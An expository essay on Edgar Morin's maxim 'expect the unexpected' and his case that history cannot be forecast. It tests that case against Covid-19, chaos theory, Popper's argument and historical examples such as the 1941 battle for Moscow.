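# Edgar Morin's "Expect the Unexpected" and His View That History Cannot Be Forecast

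## Who Edgar Morin was and what his maxim says

Edgar Morin (1921–2026) was a French sociologist and philosopher who spent most of his long career on the problem of how to study things whose parts make little sense on their own. He held that nobody can forecast history, that the world's present course probably leads to disaster, and that the improbable can still happen. His practical advice was the maxim "Attends-toi à l'inattendu" ("expect the unexpected"). He meant something fairly definite by it, and the Covid-19 pandemic offers a way to test part of that meaning.

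Morin was born Edgar Nahoum to Jewish immigrants from Salonica. After the German invasion of 1940 he went to the unoccupied south of France, where he joined the banned Communist Party and the Resistance. His surname dates from those years. According to Zaretsky (2026), in *Edgar Morin lived to 104 and became a towering Jewish intellectual*, a typo turned his cover name "Manin" into "Morin". According to Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales, in *Biography Edgar Morin*, he began to pull away from the Party in 1949 because of Stalinism, and the Party expelled him in 1951 over an article in *France Observateur*.

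This break may have contributed to his distrust of historical prediction, since the Party taught that history has a known direction, but Morin himself gave a broader explanation. In April 2020 he told CNRS News, a magazine of the French national research centre where he made his career, that his rule of life came from experience (*Uncertainty is Intrinsic to the Human Condition*, 2020). He had seen too many events that looked improbable until they happened, from Soviet resistance in the early 1940s to the fall of the USSR.

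Morin's main work, *La Méthode*, came out in six volumes between 1977 and 2004 and runs to about 2,500 pages. It starts from Pascal's remark that one cannot know the whole without the parts or the parts without the whole. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales write that much of its vocabulary comes from cybernetics and systems theory, which Morin took up during a stay at the Salk Institute in California that began in 1969. He died on 29 May 2026, aged 104, as Boursorama reported in *Mort d'Edgar Morin, monument centenaire de la vie intellectuelle française* (2026).

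### Complexity, polycrisis and positive feedback

Morin traced the word *complexity* to the Latin *complexus*, "woven together". He defined it in *Les sept savoirs nécessaires à l'éducation du futur*, a report that UNESCO published in October 1999 and then in English as *Seven complex lessons in education for the future* (2001). A whole is complex when its elements are inseparable and the parts and the whole keep acting on each other. A jet engine is only complicated, because engineers can take it apart, study each piece and put it back together. A language is complex because it exists through people speaking it and also shapes what each speaker can think and say, so studying only the speakers or only the grammar misses how it works. The French national library (BnF), in *Edgar Morin*, traces his idea of "complex thought" to his book *Science avec conscience* (1982).

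*Positive feedback* is a process in which a deviation amplifies itself. In a bank run, for example, a few depositors withdraw their money, others see the queue and join it, and the longer queue frightens still more people. Negative feedback corrects a deviation, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Morin used both terms to explain what a crisis is in an interview with Nicolas Truong of *Le Monde*, *Cette crise nous pousse à nous interroger sur notre mode de vie* (19 April 2020). In normal times, he said, a society holds deviations down. In a crisis, this regulation fails and the deviations grow into tendencies, which may end in reform, regression or revolution.

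A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that feed one another. *Polycrises and the quest for a 'new way'*, an interview with Morin in Politique Internationale, credits him with coining the word. In a January 2024 column for *Le Monde*, *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée*, he described the present polycrisis as ecological, economic, political, social and civilisational. He had drawn a simple example from the pandemic four years earlier. A virus led governments to impose lockdowns, the lockdowns stifled the economy, and states turned inward and grabbed one another's shipments of masks.

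These ideas are relevant to the maxim because they describe how something small and local can upset something very large. An observer who watches only the big trends will tend to miss it.

### The maxim in dated texts

The maxim goes back at least to the UNESCO report of October 1999, in which Morin wrote that the unexpected surprises people because they feel too secure in their theories, which have no place for anything new. He added that nobody can foresee what form the new will take, but one must expect it to come, "c'est-à-dire s'attendre à l'inattendu" ("that is, expect the unexpected").

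Morin traced the idea to the Greek tragedian Euripides, whose lines open the chapter on uncertainty: the gods spring many surprises, the expected does not come about, and a god opens a way for the unexpected. Versions of these lines close several of Euripides' plays, including *Alcestis* and *The Bacchae*, where the chorus looks back on what has just happened on stage. Morin wrote that people have not yet absorbed Euripides' "message", which is to expect the unexpected. That instruction is Morin's interpretation, since the lines themselves contain no advice.

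Another Greek, the philosopher Heraclitus, looks like an even better source. In a surviving fragment he says, roughly, that whoever does not expect the unexpected will not find it, since it is hard to track down. Morin did claim Heraclitus as a forebear, but CNRS Le Journal's *Edgar Morin ou l'éloge de la pensée complexe* describes him as inheriting a view of contradiction, in which opposites belong together. The fragment may plausibly have influenced Morin's maxim, but this is so far undocumented. The meanings also differ a little, because Heraclitus was writing about how expectation lets a searcher find something, while Morin was concerned with events that arrive whether or not anyone is looking for them.

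An earlier form of the maxim may appear in Morin's *Introduction à la pensée complexe*, first published in 1990. Its chapter on complexity and action has a section called "Se préparer à l'inattendu" ("Preparing for the unexpected"). The heading contains the maxim's practical advice but not the word "expect", so it is better called a forerunner than a first use.

By 2020 the phrase had become a personal motto. Morin told CNRS News that "expecting the unexpected" was part of his philosophy, and ten days later, in the interview with Truong, he called "Attends-toi à l'inattendu" his permanent maxim. He used it again that year in the preamble to *Changeons de voie*, a book on the lessons of the coronavirus. The preamble recounts his life and the crises of the past century, and presents his habit of expecting the unexpected as the natural result of living through them.

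Morin ended his very dark column of January 2024 with a milder version of the maxim, that the probable is not certain and the unexpected is always possible. Whereas in 1999 he had presented the unexpected as something readers had to be ready for, welcome or not, he now offered it as a reason not to give up.

### Three claims in one sentence

The maxim packs together three claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

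Part of the maxim is a historical claim that surprises keep happening and are often the events that matter most. In 1999, Morin supported it with a list of questions beginning "Who thought…?", which ran from the Sarajevo assassination of 1914 to the air strikes on Serbia in March 1999. Historians can check this claim case by case.

Another concerns what a person can know in advance. Morin put it most compactly in the interview with Truong: "l'arrivée d'un imprévisible était prévisible, mais pas sa nature" (the arrival of something unforeseeable was foreseeable, but not its nature). This is consistent, just as a fire insurer can know that some houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which ones. But the insurer also knows roughly how many will burn, while Morin gave no rate, deadline or size. His claim is therefore very hard to prove wrong, because something unforeseen always happens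 eventually. It still has some use against planners who assume that nothing will interrupt the plan.

The remaining claim is advice to stay ready. It does not follow automatically from the other two, since it is not obvious how anyone can prepare for something of unknown nature. Morin gave two answers in 1999. Before the event, people should learn strategy, by which he meant a course of action that they revise as information comes in. Afterward, they should revise their theories instead of forcing the new fact into the old theory "au forceps". The pandemic suggests a more material answer, which is to keep stockpiles. Morin blamed France's lack of masks, tests and ventilators partly on just-in-time supply, which had replaced stockpiling. He did not present stockpiles as an application of the maxim, but the connection is easy to infer, because spare capacity is useful in many different emergencies,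 including ones nobody has thought of.

Morin wrote that the future "reste ouvert et imprédictible" ("remains open and unpredictable"). His view differs from fatalism, the belief that the outcome is settled whatever people do, and from prophecy, which means saying what will come. In 2020 he used the word "prophète" to describe Bill Gates.

Morin thought some things were likely and others impossible, so his maxim does not mean that anything can happen, though it is easily read that way. He accepted that economic and social forces constrain history, though accidents divert it, and his favourite image was of sailing an ocean of uncertainty between archipelagos of certainty. In the interview with Truong, he called it very probable that the lockdown's boost to digital life would last, and he said that humans will never rid themselves of viruses and bacteria.

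### Covid-19 as a test

Truong began by asking whether the pandemic had been foreseeable. Morin replied that he was among a minority who had predicted chains of catastrophes from uncontrolled globalisation, including some from damage to the biosphere, but that he had not foreseen a viral one at all. He had told CNRS News much the same. The admission is a little surprising given his family history. The influenza pandemic of 1918 damaged his mother's heart, and doctors told her not to have children. Morin was born nearly dead, with the umbilical cord around his neck.

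Covid-19 is weak evidence for Morin's maxim. It seems to fit well, since Morin expected disasters and had not pictured this one, but a war or a financial crash would have fitted equally well. Covid-19 is a real test only of "mais pas sa nature" ("but not its nature"), the claim that nobody could have known what kind of thing was coming.

Morin himself supplied the first counterexample. He credited Gates with a talk in April 2012 in which Gates treated the Ebola epidemic as a sign of what a more contagious virus could do and said the immediate danger to humanity was a health threat, not nuclear war. The date is wrong, because the large West African Ebola epidemic only began at the end of 2013. The talk that matches Morin's description is "The next outbreak? We're not ready", which Gates gave at the TED conference in Vancouver in March 2015 and TED put online that April. Gates said there that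 if anything killed more than ten million people in the coming decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus. He explained why Ebola had been containable and described a worse pathogen, which people could carry onto a plane while they still felt well. Morin overstated the lack of response when he added that nothing was done, in the United States or elsewhere, since Gates's foundation and several governments launched CEPI, a fund for epidemic vaccines, in 2017. Morin was right that hospitals and stockpiles were not ready.

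Gates was not the only one to warn of a pandemic. France's 2008 white paper on defence and national security described a pandemic as plausible within fifteen years. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert panel set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The first known Covid-19 cases appeared about three months later.

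The WHO's 2018 list of priority diseases in effect applied Morin's maxim. Alongside named threats, it included "Disease X", a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. The list also named SARS, whose virus is closely related to the one that causes Covid-19.

Whether the "nature" of the event was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. Nobody predicted that this virus would appear in Wuhan at the end of 2019, but many specialists did predict a respiratory pandemic that would overwhelm unprepared health systems, even if a good number of them had influenza in mind. Most of the public expected neither. Morin did not distinguish between these predictions. In one answer he used the pandemic to show that the futurologies of the twentieth century had collapsed, and a few lines later he complained that the world had ignored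 an accurate warning. The second point is the stronger, and it faults people for not listening to forecasts. His explanation was that comfort and habit make disturbing messages unwelcome.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, defined unexpected events more precisely in *The Black Swan* (2007). A black swan has three properties: it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and people afterwards invent explanations that make it look predictable. Covid-19 does not meet the first condition, because history records many plagues and Taleb had warned in the book that more travel would make epidemics worse. On 26 January 2020, Taleb, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam published a short note urging governments to cut travel at once. In March, Taleb called the pandemic a "white swan",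 an event that was bound to come at some point.

Under Taleb's definition, whether an event is a black swan also depends on the observer. The book's best-known example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day until the week of Thanksgiving. The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. Similarly, a family in Montpellier in March 2020 could fairly say that nothing in their lives had pointed to a lockdown, but the members of the monitoring board could not say the same.

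## Why Morin held that history cannot be forecast

Morin never set out his case against forecasting as a single proof. He made it piece by piece, in essays and lectures over several decades. Put in order, it comes to five premises:

1. The universe is not a machine whose future a powerful enough mind could calculate, and single events can change its course.
2. In a crisis, small deviations that a society normally holds down can grow into trends.
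3. The great changes in history began as marginal movements that few people noticed.
4. Actions escape their authors, so nobody can read the future from what powerful people intend.
5. Specialists who work inside one closed discipline miss what comes from outside it.

In the UNESCO report, Morin called the prediction of human destiny an illusion and wrote that getting rid of this illusion would be a great conquest of the intellect. If the premises hold, extending today's trends does not reliably show what will happen. Each premise is true in some form, but often in a form too weak to support this conclusion.

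### Determinism and the event

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle, and so could calculate the future as easily as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. In *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, the text of a June 2005 lecture, Morin (2006) used the demon to illustrate universal determinism, one of three principles he attributed to classical science. The other two were reduction (knowing a whole from its parts alone) and disjunction (studying each problem in isolation).

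Morin thought physicists had already discredited Laplace's demon, the imagined intellect that could calculate the future from complete knowledge of the present. In the nineteenth century they came to see heat as the disordered motion of molecules, which they could predict only in bulk. Later they found uncertainty in the behaviour of single particles, and then chaos, in which a system obeys exact laws but a tiny difference at the start grows until the forecast fails. Morin granted that chaos does not refute determinism in principle, but he called determinism "inoperative" because nobody can know the starting state completely.

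The mathematics of chaos is more precise than this, and less discouraging. In a typical chaotic system, a small initial error δ₀ grows roughly as δ₀e^(λt), where λ measures how chaotic the system is. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast fails after a time of about

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast horizon, T, grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement helps very little. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days. Chaos therefore limits forecasts, but the limit still has to be worked out, and it can be very distant. Morin's example was the solar system, which is chaotic over millions of years. The French astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's present position would make its place in its orbit unpredictable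 after about 100 million years, yet astronomers still predict eclipses centuries ahead.

The historical part of the premise comes from "Le retour de l'événement" ("The return of the event"), a 1972 essay that Morin (1990) reprinted in *Science avec conscience*. He complained that sociologists, and increasingly historians, had excluded events from their subjects in favour of structures and averages. By an event he meant something improbable, accidental and singular. Whether something counts as an event depends on the system in which an observer places it. Road deaths on a holiday weekend are predictable "elements" of a statistical system, but each death is an event for the family. Events still have causes. Elsewhere in the book, Morin describes a flower pot that falls on a man passing under the window, sending him to hospital instead of to work. The pot fell and the man was passing for definite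 reasons, but explaining the accident afterwards does not make it less of an accident.

An obvious objection is that aggregates are often predictable even when individual events are not. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in Lyon on a given day next July, but they can predict that July will be warmer than January and that a steady rise in carbon dioxide will warm the planet. Demographers can estimate fairly well how many people will turn 30 in 2050, because all of them are already alive, even though no one can say which of them will die next year.

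Morin anticipated the objection that statistics could make history predictable. He replied that statistics work on large populations of individuals, whereas there are few nations and empires, and their life and death "échappent à la loi statistique" ("escape statistical law"). A society's survival, unlike that of a species, may depend on a handful of battles. He made an exception for wars in which one side is overwhelmingly stronger.

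This reply works when the question is whether a particular state will survive, but it is too sweeping as a claim about relations between societies in general, which Morin thought had no quantitative basis for statistics. In 1944 the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson examined a list of 299 wars that began between 1500 and 1931. If wars break out at random at a constant average rate of *m* per year, the share of years with *k* outbreaks should be e^(−m)m^k/k!, the Poisson distribution. With *m* at about 0.69, the formula gives 216 years with no new war, 150 with one and 52 with two. The actual counts were 223, 142 and 48. The outbreak of wars therefore follows a statistical law, as accidents do, but the law doesn't predict which years will have more wars or who will fight.

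The mathematician René Thom attacked this approach in 1980, in an article against the cult of chance. He thought that we learn nothing positive about something by calling it random, and that a scientist's job is to look for the mechanism. Morin protested that he favoured neither order nor disorder and considered them inseparable. That answers the charge of worshipping disorder, but not Thom's other point, because what looks like an accident today may follow a pattern nobody has found yet.

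### From deviation to trend

Morin developed his theory of crisis in "Pour une crisologie" (roughly, "Towards a science of crises"), a 1976 essay that reappeared in his *Sur la crise* (2020). In the UNESCO report, he described how a successful deviation starts among a few people, paralyses the regulation that had held it back, spreads like an epidemic and becomes the new normal.

Morin gave no model of this process, but the American sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple one in 1978. In it, a hundred people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, until all hundred are rioting. If the person who needed one other is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first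 person still breaks a window but nobody follows, even though a pollster who interviewed both crowds beforehand would have found them practically identical.

Granovetter's crowd examples support Morin on the hardest part of forecasting, telling in advance which deviation will catch on. They don't show that the outcomes of crises are generally unpredictable. Many crises end with the old regulation back in place. Forecasting can also become easier once a deviation has started to grow. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how many people each patient infects can often project the next couple of weeks of cases quite well.

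### Invisible beginnings

In 2005, Morin listed successful deviations, including monotheism in a polytheist world, the message of Jesus within Judaism, Paul's reworking of that message (a deviation within the deviation), Mohammed's preaching, capitalism in a feudal world, modern science in the seventeenth century and socialism in the nineteenth. Science took some three hundred years to move from the margins, through the universities, to the centre of states and companies. In the UNESCO report, Morin had also named the Buddha, Moses and Luther, along with inventions from the harness to the computer.

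He wrote there that Christianity incubated for two centuries before it spread throughout the Roman Empire. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the American sociologist Rodney Stark modeled how it might have grown. He assumed 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and growth of 40% per decade, which he chose to fit historians' estimates for later centuries. At that rate, there would have been about 7,500 Christians in the year 100, 218,000 in 200, 6.3 million in 300 and nearly 34 million in 350. In an empire of about 60 million people, Christians would have been less than half a percent of the population in 200 and more than half of it by 350. A well-informed Roman in the year 200 could reasonably have left them out of any forecast of the empire's future.

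Stark's arithmetic also creates a difficulty for Morin. It uses a constant growth rate, so a Roman who had good figures and extended the trend would have been right. But nobody had the figures or any reason to think the rate would last.

Morin's list also includes only successes. The Indian emperor Ashoka gave the Ajivikas, rivals of the early Buddhists, caves to live in, but the sect eventually died out. New Harmony, the socialist community Robert Owen founded in Indiana in 1825, fell apart in about two years. Anyone who predicted failure for every new sect and utopia would have been right nearly every time.

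Morin never claimed that most marginal movements succeed, so this does not refute him. His argument requires only a few successes that matter enormously and that nobody can identify early. But it suggests a more useful attitude than giving up on prediction. An observer can say with some confidence that any particular fringe movement will probably fail, and also that one of them may well change the world. "Invisible" is also a loose word for some of his cases, since Arab armies had destroyed the Persian Empire within thirty years of Mohammed's move to Medina in 622.

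### The ecology of action

Even someone who knew exactly what the world's most powerful people were planning would not know what they would bring about. Morin called this principle the *ecology of action*. As soon as a person acts, the action enters a web of other actions and reactions, and its surroundings can turn it against what the person intended. Morin gave the example of General Franco, who had Juan Carlos installed as king of Spain to preserve his dictatorship, but the king then helped lead the country to democracy. In 2005, Morin added the example of the Aswan dam, which Egypt built to control the Nile and produce electricity. The dam also held back the silt that had fertilised the valley, and farmers left their fields for overcrowded cities.

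Morin chose some of his examples less carefully. He said that the destructive consequences of nuclear science were "absolutely unexpected", and that Enrico Fermi had no thought of a bomb when he worked out the structure of the atom in the 1930s. Others had worked out that structure earlier, and Fermi was bombarding elements with neutrons. More importantly, the physicist Leo Szilard did expect a weapon. He filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and then assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Morin also wrote that the consequences of the French Revolution were all unexpected. Yet in 1790, nine years before Napoleon took power, Edmund Burke warned that the French army would end up obeying a popular general who would become master of the country.

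In the same chapter Morin wrote, borrowing a list from the economist Albert Hirschman, that an action may backfire, change nothing or endanger what people have already won. This is an odd use of Hirschman, who collected these ideas in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) as stock arguments against reform and thought conservatives used them much too readily. Many ambitious plans work, such as the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, which it declared gone in 1980.

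Morin also stated a more modest principle, which still holds. People can estimate the short-term effects of an action but not its long-term effects, and no action is sure to work as intended. Burke and Szilard fit this principle well enough. Each foresaw one large consequence, but Burke did not foresee the return of the Bourbons in 1814, and Szilard did not predict the Cold War in his patent on a chain reaction.

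### Closed disciplines and the crisis of 2008

Morin blamed bad forecasts partly on how universities divide knowledge. In 2005, he called economics the most mathematically advanced of the social sciences but said it predicted extremely poorly because economists cut it off from its human, social and historical setting. *Que peut-on espérer au 21e siècle ?* (Morin, 2022), the text of a lecture he gave in Rabat in 2012, compares financial speculation to an octopus, cut off from the productive economy and able to make states tremble. He also repeated a joke by the economist Kenneth Boulding that only a madman or an economist could believe in endless growth on a finite planet.

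The financial crisis of 2008 came between the two lectures, and most economists had not predicted it. As late as April 2007, the International Monetary Fund expected strong world growth for that year and the next. When Queen Elizabeth II asked economists why nobody had seen the crisis coming, a group convened by the British Academy replied in 2009, in terms close to Morin's own, that many clever people had failed "to understand the risks to the system as a whole".

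Some economists did warn, however. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that bonuses were pushing fund managers to take hidden risks and to copy one another. He added that if losses came and nobody knew where they lay, banks might stop lending to each other, as they began to do two years later. In September 2006 Nouriel Roubini of New York University told an audience at the IMF to expect a housing bust, mass mortgage defaults and a deep recession.

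Rajan fits Morin's argument less well, because he was at the centre of the profession and reached his warning by analysing incentives, a standard tool of economics. Roubini's reception fits it better, since another economist at the event objected that he had not used a mathematical model. Gillian Tett, a *Financial Times* journalist with a doctorate in anthropology, also noticed the dangers of the credit markets early, partly by treating bankers as a tribe with its own customs and subjects it did not discuss. Narrow training probably did hide the crisis from many economists. But that is a reason to look more widely and listen to dissenters, which implies that better forecasts were possible, so the failings of specialists can't show that the future is unknowable.

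### Popper's stricter argument

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion by a shorter route. His target was "historicism", by which he meant the belief that social scientists should discover the laws or trends of history and use them to predict its course. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
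2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that supports predictions in the way that theories in physics do.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore mistaken.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. To know today what scientists will first discover in 2060, someone would have to make the discovery today. In Popper's words, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He supported this with a logical argument that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can work out all its own future results in advance, because the answer would come too late to count as a prediction.

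Morin held a looser version of this idea, that nobody can predict the new because it would then not be new. The element gallium is a counterexample. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev described an unknown element that belonged below aluminium in his periodic table, and four years later a French chemist found it and named it gallium. Morin mentioned Mendeleev's table as a closed framework in which certainty is possible. The example is less of a problem for Popper's version, because Mendeleev worked out the consequences of something he already knew. He could not have said in 1871 why the table works, because physicists explained that only in the twentieth century, with quantum theory.

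Popper's argument also rests on fewer assumptions than Morin's. It would hold even in Laplace's deterministic universe and does not depend on a choice of historical examples. Elsewhere in the book, Popper added that a forecast can change what it forecasts, a point close to the ecology of action. If people believe that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, they will sell on the third day and make the prediction wrong.

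Popper acknowledged that his argument rules out predictions of history only so far as new knowledge can affect the outcome. Social scientists can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions, much as an engineer can say how to build a shelter that will withstand a typhoon. Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A trend such as population growth may last for centuries and then change within a decade, so it is risky to extend one without knowing which conditions keep it going. A forecaster who knows those conditions can at least say what will happen for as long as they last.

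### How much the argument rules out

Morin's premises are strongest against detailed, long-range forecasts about things that a war, an invention or a few people's decisions could alter. Nobody can say who will govern Russia in 2070 or what most people will believe in 2300. The premises are much weaker against short-term, statistical or conditional forecasts, some of which Morin accepted. In 2005, he said that ecologists cannot make rigorous predictions about the whole biosphere but can offer vital hypotheses, for example about global warming. In 1972, he had even hoped for a "science du devenir" (a science of becoming), which would explain how systems and events transform each other.

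Morin never supplied a way to tell how far ahead a given forecast is reliable. Researchers who study chaos can estimate λ, the rate at which small errors grow, and Richardson could count wars. Morin knew that scientists who model complex systems tended to dismiss his broader theory as "pure chattering", and he answered that they had not yet rethought the foundations of their own knowledge. He may have been right, but they have better tools for this question. Without an estimate of how far ahead each forecast is reliable, "nobody can forecast history" covers both the next world religion and the number of people over 70 in France in 2040, which demographers can already forecast fairly well.

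## Probable disaster, improbable rescue, and the historical examples

Morin made one large forecast of his own, that the world is probably heading for disaster. He also hoped that something improbable might prevent it, and he supported this with examples from history. His favourite was the German failure to take Moscow in 1941.

In his 2012 Rabat lecture, Morin defined the probable as what an observer in a given place and time projects onto the future from good information about the past and present. The same event can therefore be probable for one observer and improbable for another. The slaughter of Taleb's turkey, for example, surprised the turkey but not the butcher.

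Morin's use of "probable" differs somewhat from the ordinary one. A meteorologist who gives rain a 70% chance has already allowed for the days when the front turns away, whereas Morin's observer only extends current trends. His statement that in history the probable often does not happen can be taken to mean that trends often do not continue. That is much easier to accept than the claim that events with a well-judged 90% chance often fail to occur.

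### Metamorphosis and the five reasons for hope

Morin set out his hope most fully in "Éloge de la métamorphose" ("In praise of metamorphosis"), an essay for *Le Monde* in January 2010. In *Elogio de la metamorfosis*, the version *El País* printed the same month, Morin (2010) argued that a system that cannot solve its vital problems falls apart unless it can undergo a metamorphosis into a richer system that can solve them. He thought the Earth's societies could not cope with nuclear weapons, the degradation of the biosphere, an unregulated world economy, returning famines, and conflicts that could grow into wars between civilisations. He therefore considered disintegration probable and metamorphosis improbable but possible. In Rabat he added that a system may also regress and become more barbarous.

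Morin's model for metamorphosis was the caterpillar, which destroys and rebuilds itself inside the chrysalis and comes out as a butterfly while remaining the same animal. He preferred metamorphosis to revolution because it is just as radical but preserves life and cultural heritage. In Rabat he expected listeners to object that the idea makes sense for insects but not for humanity. He answered that humanity had already gone through one metamorphosis, when bands of hunter-gatherers in the Middle East, India, China, Mexico and Peru gave way to societies with cities, states, social classes, war and slavery. The next one would produce a world society that includes nation-states without abolishing them.

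Neither the caterpillar nor the rise of states is a good example of an improbable change. A caterpillar follows a genetic programme that has worked countless times before. States arose separately in several regions, which suggests that large farming populations tend to produce them. They also took thousands of years to appear after farming began, and they developed without the threat of nuclear weapons.

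Morin gave five reasons for hope:

1. The improbable does happen, as it did at Athens and at Moscow.
2. People and societies have dormant creative powers, like the stem cells in an adult body.
3. A crisis wakes these powers, along with destructive ones.
4. Where danger grows, so does what saves us.
5. Humanity has longed for harmony for thousands of years, in its visions of paradise, its utopias, its socialist movements and the youth revolts of the 1960s.

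Creative powers and the longing for harmony were just as present in 1914, so their presence is not evidence that a rescue is likely now. Morin himself said in Rabat that crises lead some people to look for new remedies, while others turn to the past or wait for a saviour.

The line about danger comes from "Patmos", an 1803 poem by Friedrich Hölderlin. Hölderlin wrote only that what saves grows where danger *is*. In Morin's version the two grow together, and in Rabat he explained that as things get worse, people see the peril more clearly and react faster. This sometimes happens. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals responsible. But reacting this way works only if people can still repair the damage once it frightens them. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a society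 that waits for frightening damage can still stop further warming but cannot quickly undo what has already happened.

### Moscow in 1941

In Rabat, Morin gave roughly this account of the battle for Moscow. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, shattered its armies and air force within months, and reached the outskirts of Leningrad and Moscow. But he had started a month late. The small Greek army had driven back Mussolini's invasion, Mussolini had asked Hitler for help, and German troops on their way to Greece had met resistance in Yugoslavia, especially from the Serbs. Torrential rain then bogged the Germans down outside Moscow, and a very early frost froze them there.

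Meanwhile Stalin learned that Japan would not attack Siberia, so he moved fresh troops from the Far East to the Moscow front. He also replaced the incompetent courtiers in command with Georgy Zhukov, a very able general. Zhukov counter-attacked in early December and pushed the Germans back 200 kilometres in a month. Within days of the counter-attack, Japan bombed Pearl Harbor and the United States entered the war. Morin concluded that in three days a Nazi victory in Europe had begun to look less probable, and the liberation of the occupied countries had gone from quite improbable to probable. He added that today's conditions have nothing in common with those of 1941.

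The claim that the Balkan campaign delayed the invasion by a month is the weakest part of the story. Martin van Creveld, in *The German Attack on the USSR*, pointed out that Hitler's directive set 15 May as the deadline for completing long preparations, not as the date of the invasion, and that other German planning papers mention late May or 1 June. The invasion took 152 divisions, whereas the Balkan campaign involved only 29, even on paper. Van Creveld subtracted the divisions that stayed in Greece and those meant for the reserve in Russia, which left 15.

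His best evidence is that several of these divisions sat idle. The 16th Armored Division had guarded the Turkish frontier without fighting and could have gone east by 15 May, but the army sent it only between 6 and 10 June. Van Creveld concluded that the delay was three weeks at most and came mainly from a shortage of equipment, especially vehicles. About 40% of the army's divisions had to use captured French material. He thought the conquest of Yugoslavia sped up the Greek campaign because it let the Germans go around the main Greek defences.

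The US Army history *Relationship Between the Campaigns in the Balkans and the Invasion of Russia*, on ibiblio, gave the Balkans more weight. It noted that on 27 March Hitler expected the Yugoslav campaign to delay the invasion by about four weeks, and that an army order of 7 April put the delay at four to six. But it also found that a start on 15 May was impossible anyway, because exceptional rain had left river valleys on the Polish-Russian border flooded into early June. German military writers told the Army historians that the attack might have begun three weeks earlier without the Balkans. The same writers thought that Hitler's quarrel with his generals that summer, over whether to attack Moscow or Leningrad and Ukraine, had done more harm than the delay.

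The military historian David Stahel considers the winter less decisive. In *Retreat from Moscow* (Macmillan, 2019), he places both Germany's first defeat and its turning point in the summer of 1941. Germany lacked the raw materials and factories for a long war, so it had to win quickly, while the Red Army only had to survive. By the end of the summer it had done so, and the fighting had worn down the armoured groups on which the German plan depended. In *The Battle for Moscow*, Stahel describes the drive on the capital as the latest in an unbroken series of battles, after two weeks at Minsk, two months at Smolensk and a month on the way to Kiev. On 23 November, before Zhukov attacked, the German chief of staff Franz Halder wrote in his diary that Germany would never again have an army like that of June 1941.

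Some historians disagree. Globe at War's *Barbarossa's Collapse* argues that the German army in the east was still well able to recover when the Soviet winter offensives began. If so, luck and decisions on the spot may have played a larger part, though the Germans had still lost a month.

Several of Morin's other accidents were less accidental than they sound. Mud comes to western Russia every autumn. Frost at first helped the Germans by hardening the roads for their November offensive, although deeper cold later crippled their men and engines. Japan's decision to expand southward both reduced the threat to Siberia and led to Pearl Harbor, so two of the surprises had the same cause.

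Soviet survival certainly looked improbable at the time, but it may have been less improbable than it looked. The day after the invasion, the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told President Roosevelt that Germany would need one to three months to beat Russia. According to the German broadcaster DW, Stalin ordered the evacuation of Moscow on 16 October, and panic and looting followed. Soviet survival meets Morin's definition of improbable because well-informed observers projected a German victory. But some people had better information. On 11 August Halder had noted that the Germans had counted on about 200 Soviet divisions and had already identified 360. Anyone who knew this and knew how many tanks Germany was losing had good reason to doubt a quick victory.

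Telling the story as a chain of accidents can also make Germany's failure seem less likely than it was. Suppose the chain had five independent accidents, each with a one-in-three chance. The chance of all five would be 1 in 243. But that is only the chance of Germany failing in exactly this way, and it could have failed in many others. It might even have taken Moscow and still lost the war, as Napoleon did in 1812.

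### Athens and the fall of the Soviet Union

Morin's other favourite example of rescue was the victory of little Athens over the Persian Empire. In 2010 he called it highly improbable and wrote that it had allowed democracy and philosophy to be born. In a Paris lecture in November 2016, published as *Education, democracy and global solidarity* (2021), he again traced the earliest forms of democracy to this victory.

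This gets the order wrong. Cleisthenes carried out the reforms that made Athens a democracy in 508–507 BC, about 17 years before the battle of Marathon. Philosophy was even older, and Heraclitus wrote in Ephesus, a city under Persian rule.

A weaker version of the claim is defensible. Hippias, a tyrant whom the Athenians had driven out, landed at Marathon with the Persians hoping to regain power, so a Persian victory would probably have ended the young democracy. Morin came closer to this version in one of his last books, published in Greek as *Μας δίνει η Ιστορία μαθήματα;* (2026), where he wrote that the victory soon led to the *flowering* of democracy and philosophy.

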